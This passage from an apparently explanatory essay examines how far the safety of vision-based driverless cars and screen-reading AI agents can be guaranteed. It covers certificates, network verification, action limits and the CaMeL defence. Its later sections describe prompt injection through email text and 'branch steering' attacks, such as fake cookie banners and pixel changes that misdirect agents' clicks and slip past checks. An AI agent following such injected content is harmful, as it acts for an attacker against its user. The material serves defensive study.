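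This record reveals almost nothing about deliberate attacks, because a crash rate averages over whatever the cars happened to meet. If q is the share of miles on which someone attacks the car, the overall rate is

(1 − q) · (rate without an attack) + q · (rate under attack).

When attacks are so rare that q is practically zero, the rate under attack barely affects the total, however high it is. Waymo's figures correspond to about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023, a reduction of 82%. If ten people had each tried an attack that always caused an injury, the total would have been 192 and the reduction 81%.

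The record shows that dirt, glare, graffiti and faded signs seldom lead to injuries, and it gives no evidence that the cars are vulnerable. But 271 million miles amount to a very large test with random changes, and Sutton and colleagues showed that a classifier can pass such a test and still fail on changes chosen to fool it.

A good average can also hide failures that occur in particular situations without any attacker. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. These incidents don't change the 82% figure, because nobody was hurt and Waymo's comparison with human drivers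 covers only surface streets. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer pointed out to Sataua that the software also keeps changing, so many of the miles were driven with versions no longer in use. An attack that works on one version may fail on an earlier or later one.

There appears to be no confirmed case of a malicious pixel-level attack on a vehicle in public service. Researchers carried out all the demonstrations on commercial cars. A criminal who wants a car to miss a stop sign can more simply cover or remove the sign, which also works on human drivers. A sticker attack would leave evidence on the street, but an investigator who found an odd sticker near a crash might not guess its purpose. The lack of cases is therefore stronger evidence that criminals have little motive for such attacks than that the cars would withstand them.

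### Lidar, radar and maps

Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and radar, which does so with radio waves. A flat printed patch may cause a camera system to mistake a lorry for open road, but the laser pulses still bounce off the lorry. Lidar and radar don't help much with reading signs, because they detect a stop sign as a metal plate on a post, with or without stickers.

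If a car's map lists a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even if its camera system misses or misreads the sign. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) see this reliance on maps as a limit on Waymo's safety data, because its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. These maps are least useful for temporary changes such as roadworks, where the car depends on its sensors.

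Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose an attacker can deceive the camera and the lidar independently, each 30% of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, hiding a real obstacle works 9% of the time and creating a false one works 51% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, hiding a real one works 51% of the time and creating a false one works 9% of the time. Designers have to decide which error is worse, and an unnecessary emergency stop on a fast road can be dangerous too.

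The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that sensors fail independently. The patch of Liu and colleagues disrupted robots that had two cameras and joint-position sensors. Both cameras saw the same object, and joint sensors cannot detect where the cup is. Lidar and a camera have less in common, so a single object has to mislead each in a different way, for example the lidar with its shape and the camera with its colours. An attacker can also use a separate method for each sensor. Ningfei Wang and colleagues note that researchers have already demonstrated attacks that feed false signals to cameras and lidar or drown out their readings, and that radar has been attacked too.

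Each extra sensor increases the input dimension but can make an attack harder, because a physical object has to produce consistent false readings in all the sensors at once. For a vehicle, how many input values an attacker can control, and how freely, is a better guide to the danger than the total number it receives. This also limits what we can infer about other machines from Waymo's record. Even if its cars had withstood a serious attack, the reason might have been the lidar or the map, and a household robot with two cameras would have neither.

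## What can be guaranteed for an agent that sees

Experiments can show that an attack on a robot or a web agent works, but only a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried. The available proofs guarantee very different things. The weakest, a certificate, guarantees that no change up to a stated size alters a model's output on one particular image. A closed-loop proof guarantees that a whole machine, such as an aircraft steering by camera, stays within safe bounds. A hard limit on an agent's actions makes certain harms impossible, however badly the agent misreads what it sees.

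### Certifying one image

The usual way to certify a large image network is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The method turns any classifier f into a new classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value of every copy.
2. Run f on all the copies.
3. Answer with the most common label.

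Let p be the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the new classifier gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that a small shift of the image hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies around it, so the shift cannot change the vote much. Working out the worst case gives the exact radius.

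1. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ.
2. The proof assumes nothing about f except p, so it has to allow for the f that would lose the most votes. That f gives the winning label to everything on one side of a flat cut at right angles to δ.
3. Before the attack, the cut lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The attack moves the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards it.
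4. The winning label therefore keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. This is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and the winning label's share of the votes is p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or 1.16. A change of length 0.5 leaves that label at least 91% of the votes, and a change of length 1 leaves it at least 63%. If an attacker spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, each value moves by 0.76 on the 0–255 scale. On a full-HD screenshot, each value moves by 0.12. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, so the certificate does not cover it.

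The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. With 10,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the bound is at most 0.9993, even if every copy gets the same label, so the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies raise that limit only to 3.8σ.

A certificate also does not guarantee that the answer is right. If f misclassifies 99% of the noisy copies of a road sign in the same way, the wrong answer gets a radius of 1.16 too.

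Sampling is slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. That is about 108 seconds per photograph, or six hours for an agent that looks at 200 screens, and a vision-language model would take far longer than the networks in that test. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network and is nearly ten times faster. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the vote, then calibrates its predictions on sample images. Such calibration normally assumes that new inputs resemble the sample, and an attacker can supply inputs that don't.

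### What current classifiers can certify

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to classify. The best recent systems therefore clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned pictures still differ from real photographs because the generator estimates the noise inaccurately. They searched for noise that made this error most harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that each system classified correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

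| ℓ2 radius | Steps per value, if spread evenly over 224 × 224 pixels | Earlier system (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 1.31 | 39% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 1.64 | 32% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 1.97 | 22% | 29% |

The new figures come from only 100 photographs, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. The protection also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. The new system classifies 79% of them correctly with σ = 0.5 and 68% with σ = 1, compared with 91% for the best undefended network.

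On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 62.8% of images at a radius of 0.5. The leading network on RobustBench scores 87.3% at the same radius, but that score is not backed by a proof.

### The limit for ℓ∞ changes

Shifting every value by ε changes the input by ε√n in ℓ2 distance, so a smoothing certificate with ℓ2 radius R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√n. With pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and p = 0.99, covering the usual ℓ∞ change of 8/255 would require noise with a standard deviation σ of 5.2 for a 224×224 image and 34 for a full-HD screenshot.

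Other kinds of noise have the same problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a noise distribution protects every possible f against ℓ∞ changes, its variance must grow in proportion to n in at least 99% of the values. The noise has to hide every shift the attacker is permitted to make, because f could be built to detect any one of them. Many of these shifts are at right angles to one another, each with a length of about ε√n, and by Pythagoras's theorem the noise needed to hide them adds up. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √n is almost the best that smoothing can do.

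The constant in their theorem is small, so the theorem proves much less than the Gaussian figures suggest. In the example with p = 0.99, it requires a typical noise level of only 0.06 for the 224-pixel image and 0.4 for the screenshot, compared with 5.2 and 34 for Gaussian noise. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) narrows this gap by showing that when the noise for every value is drawn independently from the same distribution, the certificates depend on n in much the same way as Gaussian ones. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) works out the best shape of noise for images that f barely gets right. It also shows that vote counts alone cannot certify a useful share of images against ℓ∞ changes much larger than 1/√n.

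Cohen and colleagues had already pointed out that larger images tolerate more noise, which is the best reply. If a picture has b times as many pixels along each side, block averaging divides the noise by b, so the classifier can handle a σ that is b times as large. The ℓ2 radius then grows by the same factor and the ℓ∞ radius stays constant. The theorems remain true, since the noise in each value does grow with n, but the picture is still recognizable.

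Gaussian smoothing cannot certify that an agent reads a price correctly under the usual ℓ∞ budget, because the noise makes small print unreadable. Erasing a decimal point of 2 × 2 pixels changes the image by 3.5 in ℓ2 norm. Under noise with σ = 34, even an ideal reader who knew exactly where to look would judge correctly whether the point was there only 52% of the time.

All these limits apply to certificates that rely only on votes, without using the structure of the data. The method by Pal and colleagues for data near flat surfaces uses that structure, and on handwritten digits it certifies some changes that smoothing cannot. They also combined the two methods to cover both sets of changes.

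### Verifying the network itself

Formal verification analyzes the network's internal computations. A verification tool takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property, such as "the label stays the same". It proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. If we knew which of the two each unit did, the network would be linear and its worst case easy to compute. A verifier first calculates the range of inputs each unit can receive as the image varies within the allowed perturbation. If a range lies wholly on one side of zero, that unit is settled. For the others, the verifier uses linear bounds that overstate what the unit can do. If the correct label still scores highest under these bounds, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, the verifier splits an unsettled unit into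 its two cases and checks each in the same way. With m unsettled units, there can be up to 2ᵐ cases.

This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set in which each network encodes a 3-SAT logic puzzle, and the network's output can cross a threshold only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. Still, not every instance is hard, and four of the competing tools solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

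The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition.

| Network | Parameters | Allowed change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a photograph classifier with 150,528 inputs | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 properties proved |
| Two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 1/255 per value | 123 of 200 proved |
| Three traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 1 to 15 steps per value | 36 of 45 disproved, none proved |
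| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 93 of 100 proved, 6 disproved |
| An aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs | 1.8 million | Not described | 6 of 6 disproved |

The result for VGG16 shows that a large network is not always hard to verify. Difficulty depends less on size than on how many units remain unsettled, which depends on the budget and on how the network was trained. Transformers, the design behind today's vision-language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations. The competition's transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. An agent model such as Qwen3-VL-8B has about 100,000 times as many parameters.

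Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify, but such networks are much less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that the better of two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way has a certified accuracy of 35.5% at a perturbation size of 8/255 and classifies 57.2% of unaltered images correctly. The leading adversarially trained network scores 75.3% under attack at the same perturbation size, but that accuracy is not proven. Faster verification alone would barely raise the certifiable network's certified accuracy, because the verifier was unfinished after 1,000 seconds on only 1.3% of the test images.

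A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main part of the competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, and the winner did so once. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but the test's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The organizers want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

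### The missing specification

A verifier can only check a property that is stated mathematically. For image classifiers, the property is usually "every image within ε of this photograph gets the same label as the photograph". A person has to label the photograph first, so this works for a test set but not for the next screen an agent sees.

A passenger wants a driverless car to brake for every pedestrian. Stating this requirement in terms of pixels would take a formula that correctly determines, from an image's 150,528 pixel values, whether it shows a pedestrian. Anyone who had such a formula could use it instead of the car's neural network.

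The rule "click only genuine buttons" is even harder to guarantee. An attacker can copy a button exactly, so that the genuine and fake versions have the same pixels. No model or person can tell them apart from the pixels alone. Doing so requires information from outside the image, such as which program drew the button.

Text has a similar problem. One test set in the competition uses classifiers that check, for example, whether a message asks a chatbot if it is human. Its designers generated rewordings of each message, converted them into lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around the results. The property to be proved is that every point in the box gets the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for the other 662. But a point in a box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording the designers didn't generate may lie outside it. The proofs also don't cover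 the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

### Proofs about a whole machine

We can sometimes specify what a machine should do without being able to describe the images it should receive. For example, "the aircraft stays on the taxiway" is a statement about the aircraft's position. Katz, Corso and colleagues proved statements of this kind for an aircraft that steers by camera in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021).

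Researchers studied a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. They trained an image generator to produce the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for other variation in the scene. They then joined the generator to the steering network, so that the combined network turns the four numbers into a steering command. This lets a verifier search over four numbers instead of all possible images. For each small range of positions and headings, it calculates every command the network could give, then uses the equations of motion to work out where the aircraft could go next. If repeating this never takes the aircraft off the taxiway, the verifier has proved that the combined system keeps it there. A competition test set based on this network had 60 properties, and nine tools solved them all.

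The proof covers only pictures the generator can make. A skid mark, a patch of glare or a printed pattern on the tarmac may produce a view that no combination of the four numbers can. The method therefore avoids high-dimensional input by assuming that an attacker can show the agent only pictures the generator can make.

A perception contract makes such an assumption explicit. Suppose the contract is that a car's camera estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane with an error of at most 0.3 metres. At each step, the car corrects half of the estimated distance. If the true distance is d, the next one is at most d/2 + 0.15 metres, so a car that starts within 0.3 metres of the centre stays within 0.3 metres. Engineers can prove this without analyzing any images, and can then test how often the camera's error stays within the limit. Tests on ordinary roads do not show that it will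 stay within the limit when someone has painted a false lane marking.

Smoothing can protect a whole sequence of decisions. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add noise to everything an agent observes. If the agent completes a task with probability p under the noise alone, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

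where B is the ℓ2 length of all the attacker's changes to all the images together. This holds even if the attacker adapts to what the agent does. But the whole task has to share one budget. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed success rate falls to 50% at B = 1.16. Spread evenly over 200 images of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 0.05 of a step per value.

### Small risks over many screens

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake on each screen, and a task takes 200 screens. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

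1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%.

To bring this down to 1%, the chance per screen would have to be 0.005%. Similarly, if each smoothing certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, there may be an 18% chance that at least one of 200 is wrong. Certified accuracy falls even faster. If 74% of images get a correct certificate, the chance that ten unrelated images all get one is only 5%.

Errors need not be independent when someone is attacking the agent. An agent with an average error rate of 0.1% might always fail on one kind of screen that appears once in a thousand. A user who rarely meets that screen is fairly safe, but an attacker who finds it can put it on a popular website, and every copy of the agent that visits will fail.

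### Limits that hold when perception fails

The most dependable guarantees assume that the agent may see anything and believe anything.

A speed limit built into a robot's motors does not depend on the camera. Safety standards for industrial robots have long used 250 millimetres per second as the reduced speed for work near people. At that speed, a moving mass of 10 kilograms has 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 5 joules at one metre per second, but the robot is four times slower. A slow arm can still pour boiling water over someone or cut them with a knife, and slowing down does not always make a car safe.

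The equivalent for a software agent is a limit on permitted actions. If an agent's payment card allows £50 a day, no product photograph can cost its owner more than £50 a day. The bank should enforce this limit, because the agent's own software registers a purchase only as a click at certain coordinates. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) cites Progent, a system of fine-grained permissions that cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%. It also cites Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent should not have access to untrusted content, sensitive data and outside communication all at once. Almost any web page contains untrusted content, so a browsing agent that follows the rule has to give up either sensitive data or outside communication. For example, it could not both read its user's email and send messages.

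Asking the user to confirm each action protects against any mistake the user notices. But approving 200 steps at five seconds each takes about 17 minutes, and the user could have done many tasks alone in that time. Developers therefore have the agent ask only about important actions, which means someone has to decide which actions are important. The request must also show what will really happen. If the agent has misread the screen and writes the description of the action itself, the user approves a description based on that misreading.

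### Separating commands from content

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich (2025), prevents instructions in untrusted content from becoming commands. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads web pages and emails but cannot use tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and passes values between them. *From Models to Services* (2026) stresses that this protection does not depend on whether either model can resist a prompt injection.

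Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Bob's last email. Text hidden in the email cannot add a step that deletes files, because the program already exists, but it can make the second model return the attacker's address. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL deals with this by recording where each value came from and checking a policy before every tool call. A policy could require that confidential files go only to people in the user's contacts. Someone has to write these policies, and a policy that is too loose lets the attack through.

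*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL was much more secure than simpler defences and completed only modestly fewer tasks. CaMeL cannot carry out some requests, such as "Do what the to-do list in this email says", because it forbids the content it reads from determining the steps it takes.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks are predictable enough to plan without seeing the screen, although screen-reading agents normally look at each screen before deciding what to do. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes a program with a branch for every situation it can foresee, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. A separate vision model supplies the information the program needs, such as whether a banner is visible and where the "close" button is. Plans averaged 41 tool calls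 and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

The design performs much worse than an unprotected agent. Foerster and colleagues say that it keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. When the design had five attempts at each task and needed only one success, it completed 62 (57%) of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. On a single attempt, it completed 31 (28%). It also used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

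In return, an attacker cannot make the agent do anything outside the plan, but can still influence which branch the agent takes and where it clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement looked like a cookie banner, and the agent's routine for closing such banners took it to the attacker's site. In another, invisible changes to an advertisement's pixels made the vision model return the attacker's coordinates. The team tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model. Neither check stopped both attacks, and the pixel attack succeeded even when the second check was strict enough to raise many false alarms.

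This design therefore blocks new instructions but leaves the agent open to adversarial examples. It also shows that agents that work through text commands have an advantage that has little to do with their robustness to altered text. A policy can check the recipient of a command such as "send email". A click at given coordinates might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, and determining which requires reading the screen correctly. Foerster and colleagues left CaMeL's policies out of their tests for this reason.

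### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed that dangerous AI systems should come with proofs about their effects on the world. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable effects, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The taxiing proof has all three on a small scale. Its world model consists of equations of motion and an image generator, its specification is set by the edges of the taxiway, and its verifier is a software tool.

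Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof applies to a model, not directly to the physical world. He argues that nobody can write down or measure enough about people, biology or a busy street for a strong guarantee to hold there, and that better AI will not soon change this. Supporters of formal verification can answer that a model need not be complete. Engineers design safe bridges using models that overestimate the load, and a world model can similarly include uncertainty.

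That answer works for weight and speed, where a cautious upper limit is easy to state, but less well for vision. A world model for a camera would have to include every picture an attacker could produce, and the proof would then have to deal with adversarial examples. The proposal is more convincing for an agent whose specification limits what it can do, because the proof can treat the camera as untrustworthy.

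### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, and the article lists adversarial examples as one such attack. Developers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks, and may also use backup systems and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness.

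An agent that reads screens could become high-risk if an employer used it to filter job applications, but reading screens alone does not make it high-risk. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take Article 15's requirements into account when it revises those rules.

The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses on the Act's high-risk list and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

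Bastounis and colleagues argue that "generically-worded, unquantified" rules on reliability must acknowledge the theorems on inevitability. If every accurate classifier has adversarial examples, a law that requires resilience without specifying how much may be impossible to satisfy. But the wording they quote comes from amendments that the European Parliament adopted in 2023. The final article requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, and a company could meet that requirement even if its classifier had adversarial examples. The measurements of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also suggest that the theorems guarantee little for real images.

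Their complaint about missing numbers is stronger. Article 15 gives no norm, budget or minimum robust accuracy, so two inspectors could disagree about the same system. A regulator could require, say, 60% certified accuracy on photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 1, a level Hedayatnia and colleagues have reached. But a company could pass that test with a system that follows instructions on a web page or misses a stop sign with stickers on it. A limit on what the system can do without a person's approval would be easier to check and cover those cases too.
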